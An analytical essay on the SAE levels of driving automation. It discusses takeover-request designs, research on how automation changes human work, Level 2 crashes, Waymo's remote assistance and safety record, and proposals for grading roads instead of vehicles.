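Warning takes distance. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba who studies how people and machines share control, did the arithmetic for a car that gives ten seconds' notice. In 稲垣 (2018), *何のための自動運転？*, the slides of a Japanese talk whose title asks what automated driving is for, the car covers 333 metres in that time at 120 km/h and 167 metres at 60 km/h. The same sum for the speeds at which Mercedes sold or planned its systems gives:

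| Speed | Distance covered in ten seconds |
|---|---|
| 64 km/h (40 mph), Drive Pilot's American limit | 178 m |
| 95 km/h, the higher limit described by heise online | 264 m |
| 130 km/h (81 mph), the later system that Mercedes planned | About 360 m |

A car can anticipate some limits from much further away, since a map shows where the motorway ends. Debris in the lane or a failing sensor may give no such notice. To guarantee the driver ten seconds to take over, the system would have to recognise a problem it can't handle while still hundreds of metres away from it. A Level 4 car can start to slow down at once. Braking fairly gently from 120 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, it would stop in about 185 metres, just over half the distance the Level 3 car covers while it waits for its driver. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, so a good Level 4 system would try to reach the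 hard shoulder.

A Level 3 user may be reading or watching a film, which Level 3 permits, when the request to take over comes. They have to notice it, look up and work out what is wrong. Inagaki divides situation awareness into the usual three parts: noticing that something is happening, identifying its cause, and predicting what will happen next. Someone who has been supervising the car may already have most of this awareness, but a Level 3 user may have to build all of it in ten seconds and then drive well.

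A reporter for Good Morning America who tried Drive Pilot before its American launch described the takeover request as beeps that grew louder and a tug from the seat belt. Such a request can be hard to ignore, but the driver may still not understand what is happening on the road. Inagaki's warning example involves professionals. In June 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected at high altitude after the airspeed readings became inconsistent. The pilots handled the aircraft badly, and it crashed into the Atlantic. By Inagaki's figures, a long-haul pilot who flies 800 to 900 hours a year controls the aircraft manually for only about three of them. One accident doesn't show how often handovers fail, but it does show that training and an obvious alarm may not be enough, and ordinary drivers have far less training.

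The car might use a camera to check that its driver is fit to take over, but Inagaki sees a problem with this. At Level 2 the driver is supposed to watch the road, so where they look is informative, even if it can't show whether their mind is wandering. At Level 3 they are free to look elsewhere, and repeated alerts to look ahead defeat the purpose of the feature. If the driver seems unfit when a takeover is needed, the car can request one anyway and risk getting no response. It can instead handle the situation itself, as a Level 4 system does, or request a takeover first and handle the situation only if the driver doesn't respond.

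### Inagaki and Sheridan's repairs

Inagaki analyzed this last possibility with Thomas Sheridan, the co-author of the undersea scale. They criticized the definition of Level 3 in the 2016 edition of J3016. Under that definition, the system asks the person to take over and disengages after an appropriate time, which leaves nobody driving if the person has not responded by then.

Inagaki and Sheridan used Sheridan's older ten-level scale, with an added half-step at 6.5, to generate other ways to make the request. (Those numbers have nothing to do with the SAE levels.) They compared four designs:

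| Design of the request | If the driver does not respond | If the driver refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Timed, as in the 2016 definition: take over within a set number of seconds | The system switches off and nobody is in control | The driver has no way to refuse |
| Confirmed, from level 5: the system stays on until it detects that the driver is driving | The system keeps control and makes for a safe state | The driver does not need to refuse |
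| With a veto, from level 6: take over in time, or decline | The system switches off and nobody is in control | The system keeps control and makes for a safe state |
| Immediate, from level 6.5: take over now, because the system is switching off | Nobody is in control almost at once | The driver has no way to refuse |

To rank the designs, let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over and *v* the probability that they use the veto. Let *a* be the benefit of a successful takeover by the driver, *b* the benefit when the system reaches a safe state by itself, and *c* the cost of a car that nobody controls. The expected values are:

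- Timed: *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- Confirmed: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*
- With a veto: *pa* + *vb* − (1 − *p* − *v*)*c*

The veto design beats the timed one by *v*(*b* + *c*), which Inagaki and Sheridan call the value of veto power. The confirmed design beats the veto design by (1 − *p* − *v*)(*b* + *c*), because it also rescues drivers who don't respond at all. The immediate design ranks last, since fewer drivers can take over without notice and those who do will drive worse.

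Suppose drivers accept 95 of 100 requests, would veto 3 if they could, and ignore 2. The timed design then leaves 5 cars with nobody in control, the veto design leaves 2, and the confirmed design leaves none.

The ranking depends on Inagaki and Sheridan's stated assumption that drivers are equally likely to take over under the timed, confirmed and veto designs. That might not hold, because a driver who knows that the car will stop by itself may not bother to take over. Suppose that only 85 drivers in 100 respond to the confirmed request, compared with 95 for the timed one. Ten more cars then have to stop automatically, as do the five that would have been out of control. The confirmed design would rank below the timed one only if 10(*a* − *b*) were greater than 5(*b* + *c*). In other words, the advantage of a driver's takeover over an automatic stop would have to be more than half the advantage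 of an automatic stop over having nobody in control. On a motorway, that is hard to believe unless the automatic stop is very dangerous. The ranking therefore looks fairly robust, although Inagaki and Sheridan derived it from assumed quantities and did not test any drivers.

They also considered having the car brake gently as it makes the request, which might get the driver's attention and gives them more time. This helps the timed and veto designs. It also helps the confirmed design if the driver handles emergencies better than the system does. If the system is better, braking can make things worse because it encourages the less capable driver to take over.

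The best design in the ranking no longer fits the 2016 definition of Level 3, because the system acts as a fallback. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it isn't Level 4 either, since a Level 4 system must not rely on anyone to respond. They found the design in SAE's 2014 edition, where "High Automation" meant a system that would alert the driver several seconds ahead and reach a minimal risk condition itself if the driver failed to act. SAE said its 2016 revision kept the functional distinctions of 2014, but Inagaki thinks the two editions only look alike. He and Sheridan suggest that SAE either restore the old High Automation as a level between 3 and 4 or redefine Level 3 so that the system performs the fallback when the driver does not respond. Inagaki thinks Level 3 is not worth realising without one of these changes.

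A defender of the SAE scheme could reply that no level is missing because every design already has a place. A system that can always bring the car to safety unaided doesn't depend on the driver, so it is at Level 4 even if it first asks the driver to take over. If it can do so only most of the time, the 2021 text puts it at Level 3. But two Level 3 cars can then behave very differently when a driver has fallen asleep, and a buyer can't tell from the level which car will do what.

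Regulators have adopted something close to the second repair. German authorities approved Drive Pilot under United Nations Regulation 157, which requires the car to begin a manoeuvre to a safe stop if the driver ignores a request to take over. This requirement removes much of the danger in the 2016 definition, but it makes a Level 3 car do part of a Level 4 car's job.

### When the conditions stay the same

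The best argument that the levels are ordered by difficulty compares systems under the same conditions. If a Level 3 and a Level 4 system both work in daytime motorway traffic below 60 km/h, both must do all of the driving there, but the Level 4 system must also reach a minimal risk condition every time, with no help from anyone in the car. Any system that can do this could also serve as the Level 3 system, because it needs less from the person than Level 3 allows. Under the same conditions, then, the Level 3 requirements can't be harder for the machine to meet than the Level 4 ones. A company that found its drivers unreliable could always meet the Level 3 requirements by building a Level 4 system.

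Mercedes's hardware fits the same order at lower levels. WardsAuto reports that the sensors and central computer of its Level 2++ system can carry over to Level 3, and the main additions would be fully redundant steering, braking and power. If the brakes fail, a Level 2 car can rely on an attentive driver, but a Level 3 driver may be watching a film, so the car needs a second way to brake at least until the driver takes over.

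Level 3 can be harder than Level 4 because the car and the driver must be safe together. An engineer can test a redundant brake thousands of times under controlled conditions, but the driver is different in every car and may be asleep, drunk or in the back seat. Without a fallback driver, the system no longer depends on a component that nobody can specify, but the machine must bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Which of these matters more depends on the conditions. In slow, mapped traffic, a safe stop may be simple to automate, so the driver is the larger problem. On a fast road without a hard shoulder, the machine may be unable to stop safely.

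Betz and colleagues report a similar objection from the heads of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver assistance technology. They call the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 unnecessary because the levels differ only in the safe-stop requirement and how vigilant the driver has to be. They also think the distinction can lead to failures by design. But drivers can still use it to know whether they are allowed to sleep, which seems a good reason to keep it in some form.

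The argument from fixed conditions also applies to fewer cases than the levels appear to cover, because companies choose the level and the conditions together. The Docklands trains needed no driver on their closed track in 1987, while carmakers in the 2020s struggled to make a Level 3 motorway system worth buying. The level alone is not enough to tell which was harder. Inagaki's talk ends with the suggestion that SAE should perhaps have called its categories "modes", since a higher level of driving automation is not "higher-level" in the sense of better or more advanced.

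### Level 5 as the destination

Waymo's John Krafcik told technology conferences that fully self-driving cars had arrived. A year later, he said he doubted that anyone would ever achieve Level 5, because autonomy would always have some constraint on it. The two remarks are consistent if "fully self-driving" means Level 4, at which the car needs no driver within its operational design domain. But an audience that had learned to think of Level 5 as the end goal could easily have heard the second remark as a retreat from the first.

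His doubt dates from 2018, and driving systems have improved a great deal since then, so it is weak evidence about what engineers can eventually build. Betz and colleagues also put Level 5 decades away, but they take it to mean driving everywhere, at any time and in all conditions. J3016 requires only what a human driver could manage, so a Level 5 system may stop for a blizzard that would stop a person too. Level 5 therefore does have a condition, which partly answers Stayton and Stilgoe's complaint about an unconditional category. Proving that a system meets this condition is difficult. If a car will operate only on certain streets, a company can test it there. To show that a car can drive wherever a person could, the company would have to test it in Phoenix, Rome and New Delhi, and on every mountain track that a competent local could drive.

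A robotaxi company doesn't need to attempt level 5. It can add one city at a time, then motorways, then snow, and each addition enlarges the operational design domain while the level stays at 4. It also has reason to leave out the last rural roads, which would cost a lot to prepare for and bring few passengers. Almost all the improvement in driverless taxis since they began commercial service has therefore happened within level 4.

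Level 5 is also not the most that a machine could do. A car that drove safely through fog too thick for any human driver would exceed the definition, but there is no Level 6 for it. In the MIT News interview, Mindell rejected full autonomy as the logical end point for cars but allowed that it may be a valuable idea for guiding research. Some private buyers may also want full autonomy. A person who gives up driving altogether but still hopes to visit relatives at the end of an unmapped farm track would need something close to Level 5.

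## Whether automation simply takes over human work

Numbered levels of automation can encourage what researchers call the substitution myth. Each step from Level 0 to Level 4 gives the machine more to do, which can suggest that the person has that much less to do and that nothing else changes. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted design, defines the myth as the assumption that automation can replace human tasks directly without fundamentally changing the system. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, trace the term to work that Nadine Sarter and colleagues published in 1997.

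The task counts by Seppelt and colleagues suggest that the substitution myth is false, since a Level 2 driver has more tasks than a Level 0 driver. This is not evidence that automation saves no labour, because a company can need fewer people after it automates even though the work of those who remain has changed.

### Dekker and Woods's argument

The best-known attack on the myth comes from Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*. The first half of their title is a nickname for lists like Fitts's, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

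1. To raise the level of automation, a designer moves a function from a person to a machine.
2. The move changes the work that remains, because people have to adapt their skills and routines and take on new tasks.
3. A list of who does what records the move but not these changes.
4. The list therefore does not describe the new system.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Bradshaw and colleagues illustrate this premise with the example of someone who writes an essay on a computer instead of with a pencil. The computer speeds up some of the work, but it requires different skills and is no help in a power cut.

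The third premise is easier to dispute, because a designer can add the new tasks to the list. SAE's committee did this at Level 2, where the definition requires the driver to supervise the system. But even an updated list leaves out how the tasks depend on each other, such as what a supervisor needs to know before stepping in and how long it takes to find out.

Dekker and Woods had met this problem in an earlier experiment on air traffic control, reported in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999). Under a proposed system, pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would step in only for exceptions. The researchers taught the rules to working controllers, pilots and dispatchers, then gave them simulated incidents to resolve together, including a radio failure and a loss of cabin pressure.

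Controllers who stepped in early had little evidence to justify it and added to their own workload. If they waited, they had to take over in the middle of a situation that might be getting worse. Software that flagged exceptions didn't solve this problem, because it typically flagged them too early or too late. A controller who sees two aircraft converging also has to judge whether the crews are already dealing with it. Sheridan's ten levels specify who acts and who informs whom, but not how a supervisor makes that judgement. The participants were new to the rules and might have improved with practice, but the experiment shows how a job with fewer routine tasks can involve harder decisions.

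De Winter and Dodou defend the older approach, arguing that the Fitts list never treated people as interchangeable with machines, since it gave prominence to human abilities such as judgement and improvisation. They also complain that theories of human-machine teamwork are hard to test and don't tell an engineer whether to automate a given function. This is a fair objection to Dekker and Woods's recommendation to give up function allocation altogether. Someone still has to decide whether the driver or the car brakes, though that decision doesn't settle whether the driver can do the remaining tasks.

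### What the machine leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the work that automation leaves to people. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers often saw operators as unreliable and tried to remove them. The designers still left operators whatever tasks could not be automated, a practice later writers call leftover allocation. An operator's job can then become an arbitrary collection of tasks.

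One task that automation leaves to people is monitoring. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Alarms can take over this task, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the correction is no longer enough.

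Automation also creates coordination work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Supervisors of automated equipment may also not know how their actions will combine with the machine's. Dekker and Woods describe a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors were so unsure of this that they often let faults escalate.

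Skills also fade without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. She also noted a concern that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned by running them manually, an advantage that later generations would not have. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might therefore need the largest investment in training.

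De Winter and Dodou point out that the 1951 Fitts report had already warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in manual control.

Bainbridge thought these problems were worse in some automated systems than in others. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she thought the machine should shut itself down. An aircraft in flight can't simply shut down, so someone or something has to stabilise it. A car falls in between, depending on the road. Level 4 handles the takeover problem much as she suggested, by leaving the safe stop to the machine, while Level 2 leaves the problem with the driver.

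### The four duties of a Level 2 driver

*Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), an opinion article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, applies this research to the SAE definition of Level 2. While the system steers and controls speed, the driver has four duties:

| Duty | What it requires | Whether a person can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Perform the rest of the driving task at all times | Watching for vehicles, people and obstacles, and deciding how to respond | Yes, for a time, but it gets harder on a long and uneventful drive |
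| Supervise the system and intervene as necessary | Spotting a mistake while there is still room to correct it | Often, if the mistake shows early, but a drifting car may be about to correct itself |
| Decide when it is appropriate to switch the system on or off | Knowing the system's limits and recognising when the car is near one | Only in part, because some limits are not visible from the driver's seat |
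| Perform the whole driving task immediately when required | An up-to-date grasp of the traffic | Yes, if attentive, but the definition promises no warning |

An alert driver can usually manage most of these duties. But all four depend on the same attention, so a driver who looks down at a phone fails at all of them at once. In the second duty, the driver also faces the same dilemma as Dekker and Woods's controllers. At 110 km/h a car covers about 30 metres a second, so a driver who gives the car two seconds to correct a drift has travelled about 60 metres before acting.

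*Unsafe At Any Level* treats the four duties as a clear example of leftover allocation and says that people cannot keep up monitoring for long. The claim about monitoring may be too strong for driving, because Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from studies in which very little happened, and a busy road has far more to look at. An empty motorway at night is closer to the conditions of those studies.

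SAE's committee could also reply that J3016 classifies systems and, in its own words, "imposes no requirements". It contains no claim that drivers will manage what the design requires of them. Two carmakers can meet the same definition with very different support for the driver, such as a camera that follows the driver's eyes or a sensor that checks for a hand on the wheel. The level doesn't cause the weaker design, but it also doesn't show which design a car has.

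### Whether the levels contributed to crashes

In March 2018 Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, died when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla said the crash could only have happened because he was not paying attention, despite several warnings from the car. By early 2020, according to *Unsafe At Any Level*, automated vehicles had been involved in six fatal crashes, five in Teslas with Level 2 systems and one in an Uber. The article describes both the vehicle designs and the deaths as symptoms of a larger failed system, the levels of automation themselves.

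Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars who worked on Google's project, made a more cautious version of the claim in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018). He thought the levels played a "small, but real role" in the Tesla deaths. In his view, putting driver assistance and driverless cars on one numbered scale encourages people to see Tesla's Autopilot as a primitive self-driving car, and a driver who thinks the car almost drives itself may stop watching the road.

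These two pieces show that people died in cars with Level 2 systems. The claim that Huang was inattentive comes from Tesla, which had an interest in making it. Without a figure for the distance driven, the six crashes also can't show whether the systems made driving more or less dangerous overall.

If people are poor at monitoring reliable machines, it is reasonable to infer that some drivers will predictably stop paying attention, so a carmaker can't treat each case as a surprise. *Unsafe At Any Level* argues that a designer may be legally liable for an accident that scientists already knew how to foresee. A survey of 1,212 owners by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety is consistent with this inference. It found drivers willing to do other things or look away from the road while the system was on.

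None of this shows that the levels are to blame. That would require evidence that they led engineers to divide the work badly or led drivers to trust the car too much, and neither piece identifies an engineer or a driver whom they influenced in this way. Templeton's history also includes evidence of other causes. Carmakers had demonstrated autopilot features as early as 2006, seven years before NHTSA published its levels, and Tesla was selling an option called "full self driving" for 5,000 dollars before the feature existed. He accepts that the levels are not solely responsible for the public's confusion and gives carmakers much of the blame. The levels could plausibly have made a modest contribution, but the product's name and its behaviour on the road probably influenced Tesla drivers more than an engineering standard did. Investigators could look for such a contribution by asking drivers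 who survive Level 2 crashes what they had believed the car could do and where they had learned it.

### The people behind a driverless taxi

At Level 4 nobody in the car has to supervise, but some of the work moves to people outside it. Waymo (2026) disclosed that, as of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. The fleet was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 rides for every hour an agent was on duty.

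Waymo's remote assistance agents work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. They give the car advice and support, and the company insists that they don't steer or drive it. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports one exception, an American team that handles crashes and safety incidents and can move a stopped vehicle. The team also deals with the police and arranges towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

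This is coordination work that a conventional taxi doesn't need, and it can fail in its own ways. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven American operators and found that the communication delay between cars and remote staff varied by company, and that each company apparently decided for itself how much delay was safe. Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office replied that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car cast doubt on this. Markey was preparing legislation on remote assistance, so his office was not a neutral judge. Still, its report makes the sensible point about levels that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a safety driver, since the remote work matters more as the work in the car disappears.

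A taxi driver also does work that is not part of the driving task in J3016, and people may notice it only when the driver is gone. For example, drivers discourage passengers from making a mess. King (2026), in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet Handlers*, describes what passengers do when no driver is there to deter them, and staff have to clean it up. Drivers also wake passengers who are asleep at the end of the ride. In The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026), a man who had dozed off on his way home from a party in Los Angeles recalls firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right. The fire service had taken over part of a driver's job, and the J3016 levels don't record such transfers of work.

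### Jobs that did disappear

Still, Waymo's staffing suggests that automation can reduce human work, not only move it around. If only a third of Waymo's 3,000 vehicles were on the road at once, the same number of conventional taxis would need 1,000 drivers, compared with Waymo's 70 remote agents. Counting cleaners, mechanics and engineers narrows the gap, but conventional taxis need cleaning and repair too.

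Driverless trains are a clearer case of automation taking over human work. Nobody has to sit at the front of a Docklands train in case the automation fails, so the driver's job did not become a monitoring job in the same seat. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that removing people can be a reasonable goal for some jobs in manufacturing. These cases can still fit Bainbridge's account, because she quoted earlier researchers who observed that even highly automated systems, such as electricity networks, need people for supervision, maintenance and improvement. A railway without drivers can still need people for all three, though they work away from the train and there may be fewer of them.

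The people who drew up the best-known levels did not believe in simple substitution either. In the abstract of *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can create new coordination demands for the operator. The myth still persists in workplaces. *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (2026) cites research that found misconceptions about automation, including the idea that machines simply replace people, even in places known for innovation in the field. This doesn't show that anyone learned the idea from a chart of levels. But the shortened ten-level list, which omits the columns and arrows of the 1978 version, shows the computer's share growing without showing how the person's work changes, so readers have to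 remember that themselves.

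## Whether more automation is better, and which technologies the levels favour

A scale that shows only the computer's share of the work growing can make the growth itself look like an improvement. People may then judge a Level 4 system better than a Level 2 system because 4 is higher. The scale might also lead investors and governments to pay for sensors and computers and neglect roads, if people measure progress by how much a car does alone. These two effects are separate, since someone could want cars to do all the driving and still think smart roads are the way to get there.

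### How an order becomes a ranking

Calling a Level 4 system better because it performs more functions assumes that it is good for the machine to perform more of them. Whether it is good depends on the user. A blind person can't drive a Level 2 car but could travel alone in a Level 4 taxi, while someone who drives mountain roads for pleasure would lose that pleasure if the car did the driving.

The names of the levels make this extra step easy to miss. SAE's scale starts at "No Driving Automation", which describes ordinary driving by what it lacks, and ends at "Full". One could instead count the human's functions, from "No Human Driving" to "Full Human Driving". This reversed scale would carry the same information, but a driverless taxi would sit near the bottom.

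The researchers who drew up the early scales did not mean them as rankings of merit. Endsley and Kaber, for example, meant theirs to help designers find a suitable division of work. In 2000 Sheridan remarked that people had taken the published level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020), which quotes the remark, proposes a different way to think about the choice.

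### A second dimension

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects that on a single scale from human control to computer automation, designers can gain one only by giving up the other. He draws two axes instead, one for automation and one for human control. A phone camera is high on both. It sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the photographer frames the picture, chooses the moment and can tap the screen to move the focus.

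Not every technology needs both high automation and high human control, and a mousetrap has little of either. Airbags and pacemakers need high automation and little human control, because nobody has time to step in. Bicycles and pianos need little automation and high human control, because people ride and play for the sake of doing it themselves.

Shneiderman works through the four combinations with devices that give pain medication to hospital patients:

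| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents doses that are too frequent or too large in total | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine chooses a safe dose from sensors and medical data and explains the limits |
| **Low human control** | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals | The machine chooses the doses by time of day, activity and readings from body sensors |

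The drip bag gives the same amount whether or not the patient is in pain. Moving right along the bottom row adds a lot of technology, but the sensors can't measure the patient's pain. The trigger lets the patient report it with hardly any automation. It also creates a risk of overdose, so the device locks for six to ten minutes after each dose. A ten-minute lock allows at most six doses an hour. The design at top right keeps the trigger and has the machine calculate the amount, while staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of devices. On a single scale of automation, replacing the trigger with doses chosen by the machine would count as a step up, even though it discards the patient's own report of pain.

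The top-right device is a sketch, and Shneiderman reports no trial that compares the four. The trade-off he rejects still holds within any single decision, since if the machine sets the dose, the patient does not. Control and automation can both be high because the task contains several decisions, and here the patient decides when to receive a dose while the machine decides how much to give. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 table covered one decision step, so the objection applies mainly to people who later used their scale for whole systems.

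What counts as control is also unclear. Shneiderman includes lifts among his examples of high automation with high control, because passengers choose the floor and can see where the lift is. A passenger in a driverless taxi also chooses the destination, yet Shneiderman rated the self-driving cars of 2020 as having too little human control. He could reply that streets, unlike lift shafts, aren't standardised, so someone has to be able to deal with snow, vandalism and roadworks. But that person could be in a remote centre, and he expects some of the supervision of cars to move there. He acknowledges that objective measures of automation and control are still to come.

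His diagram has a favoured corner, as the ladder has a favoured end, but unlike the ladder it also marks dangers at both extremes. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a flight control system relied on a single sensor and Boeing left the system out of the pilots' manual. As an example of excessive human control, he mentions trains whose drivers could take curves too fast until railways installed equipment to prevent this.

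### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's crash record supports the view that more automation is better. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Both rates include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 182, which is 82 per cent fewer. The reduction was 95 per cent for crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

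Waymo chose the method, which raises the human crash rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, which favours Waymo, the benchmark falls to about 2.56, but the reduction is still 74 per cent. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that insurers fund, made their own comparison from federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. The institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, though the researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

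This is good evidence that one Level 4 system is much safer than the average human driver on city streets in a few warm American cities. It also refutes the idea that a car is always safer with a person at the wheel. But the evidence doesn't extend to Level 4 systems in general. The researchers found 159 crashes serious enough for a driver to report to the police, and 70 of them involved cars from Cruise, Zoox and other companies that do not publish their driverless mileage. Without that mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate for those companies or for Level 4 as a whole.

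The comparison also doesn't distinguish between the lower levels, because Waymo's benchmark includes all the passenger vehicles that people drive in those areas, with or without driver assistance. To show that safety rises with the level, researchers would need separate rates for Levels 0 to 4 on the same streets. If Level 2 were less safe than Level 0, safety would not rise consistently with the level, even if Level 4 were the safest.

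Even for Waymo, the reduction varies by city. It is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. Most of the difference comes from the human benchmarks, which are 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates are closer, at 0.67 and 0.86.

The benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had more trouble. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune report (Sataua, 2026), says that six days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways without a driver. The department also cited a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company said that nobody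 was hurt and that there were no collisions. The cars were at Level 4 before the ban and are still at Level 4 on city streets, so their level did not indicate where they could be trusted.

Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher who co-wrote the survey on the names of the levels, told Fortune that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles may have been driven by a different system from the one now on the road. He also thinks that being as safe as human drivers is only a starting point and that a company that wants to expand should be far safer.

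In *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar*, an article for the advocacy site Streetsblog, Fitzgerald (2026) questions the comparison with human drivers altogether. Fitzgerald would rather cities invested in public transport, and cites a finding that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders. That finding covers people driving ordinary cars, so it can't show that a bus is safer than a Waymo. But a city with a limited transport budget has to choose between them, and a bus with a human driver may be the better purchase despite its lower level of automation.

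### From autonomy to sensors

The technical bias that Stayton and Stilgoe describe depends on people taking autonomy to mean that the car manages by itself, and on developers and journalists measuring progress by level. Adding sensors and computing power to the car therefore looks like progress. Detailed maps, connections between vehicles and smart roads can make the same trip possible, but they count only as conditions in the operational design domain, so they get less attention and, presumably, less money.

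The definition of Level 5 gives this argument some support. A Level 5 car has to go wherever a human driver could, so it can't depend on roadside sensors, which most roads lack. If a country equipped all its motorways and city streets so that cheap cars could drive themselves there, those cars would still be only Level 4. In *Highway Readiness Assessment for SAE Levels of Automation and V2X Notification*, Italiano, Marino and colleagues (2026) devised an index of how well a motorway supports each group of SAE levels. They left out Level 5 because, in their view, it needs no support from the road.

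Their findings for the other levels go against the idea that a higher level means a more independent car. They asked 17 professionals how much automated driving would suffer if a feature of the road were missing or in poor condition, on a scale from 0 (minimal) to 2 (strong). The average score for detailed maps rose from 0.9 at Levels 1 and 2 to 1.7 at Levels 3 and 4. The averages for road markings, maintenance and road design each rose by 0.2. This is a small survey of opinions, and two of the researchers work for a company in an Italian motorway group, which has reason to consider roads important. But it makes sense that a car without a supervising driver would need clearer markings and somewhere safe to stop.

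Maps do not fit Stayton and Stilgoe's argument well. They may get little publicity, but Waymo, the leading Level 4 operator, has not neglected them. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars travel only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance.

Railways are also a difficult case for the argument, because their Grades of Automation are numbered too but haven't led engineers to neglect the track. A railway can plan its track, signals and trains together, while a carmaker has to design for existing roads. This suggests that who owns the infrastructure matters more than whether there are numbered levels.

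Low-speed shuttles test the argument within the SAE levels. Their developers call them Level 4 but confine them to a small area or alter the surroundings to suit them, so their design is closer to light rail than to a converted car. This approach doesn't lower a shuttle's level, since a shuttle on a prepared route gets the same number as a taxi in San Francisco traffic. But an official comparing two Level 4 proposals couldn't tell from the level which one would need roadworks.

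### Grading the road

Stayton and Stilgoe suggest looking at a scheme that grades roads instead of vehicles. It came out of INFRAMIX, a European research project, and Carreras, Daura and colleagues (2018), in *Road infrastructure support levels for automated driving*, set it out on behalf of two motorway operators, one Austrian and one Spanish. It applies to stretches of road, so a single motorway can have several classes:

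| Class | What the road provides | How often data must reach the car |
|---|---|---|
| E | Nothing digital, so the car has to read the road and its signs | Never |
| D | A digital map with fixed signs, such as speed limits | Occasionally |
| C | Changing information as well, such as variable speed limits, incidents and weather | Every few seconds |
| B | The live movements of individual vehicles, from roadside sensors | Within milliseconds |
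| A | Advice to vehicles on speed, lane and distance from others | Within milliseconds |

Carreras and colleagues put the range of a car's own sensors at 200 to 300 metres along the road and say that roadside data could extend the car's view to 700 or 800 metres. At 130 km/h, a Level 3 car must detect an obstacle from 360 metres away to give ten seconds' notice. The sensors of 2018 could not do that, but a class B road could have reported the obstacle. Sensors have improved since, but they still can't detect obstacles around a bend.

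Even the road operators treated this help as optional. Their classes are independent of the SAE levels, and a Level 3 car does not need a class B road. In workshop slides on the scheme, Harrer (2019) says that automated vehicles will have to cope with class E roads anyway, and that better roads bring more comfort, safety and capacity. A carmaker that must design for class E has little reason to pay for equipment that works only on class A. Readers can also misinterpret the classes as they do the SAE levels, by assuming that every road should reach class A. Carreras and colleagues note that stretches where traffic flows freely need no fixed traffic control systems, so a lower class may be adequate there.

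Austria's motorway operator has built the scheme's classes into its database, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Infrastructure support levels for automated driving*. Still, levels for roads have had less attention than levels for vehicles. *Classification of Roadway Infrastructure and Collaborative Automated Driving System*, an article in one of SAE's own journals, notes that there is little research on standard levels for roads and proposes five of its own. Stayton and Stilgoe would expect this imbalance, although its existence doesn't show what caused it.

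### China's connected roads

China's car industry uses the same six levels, and this has not stopped the government from paying for connected roads. Xinhua's *China cultivates robust ecosystem for intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) describes both the levels and the pilot schemes, which link vehicles, roadside equipment and remote computers in 20 cities. The ministry in charge also plans digital upgrades to traffic signals and road markings, according to Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026).

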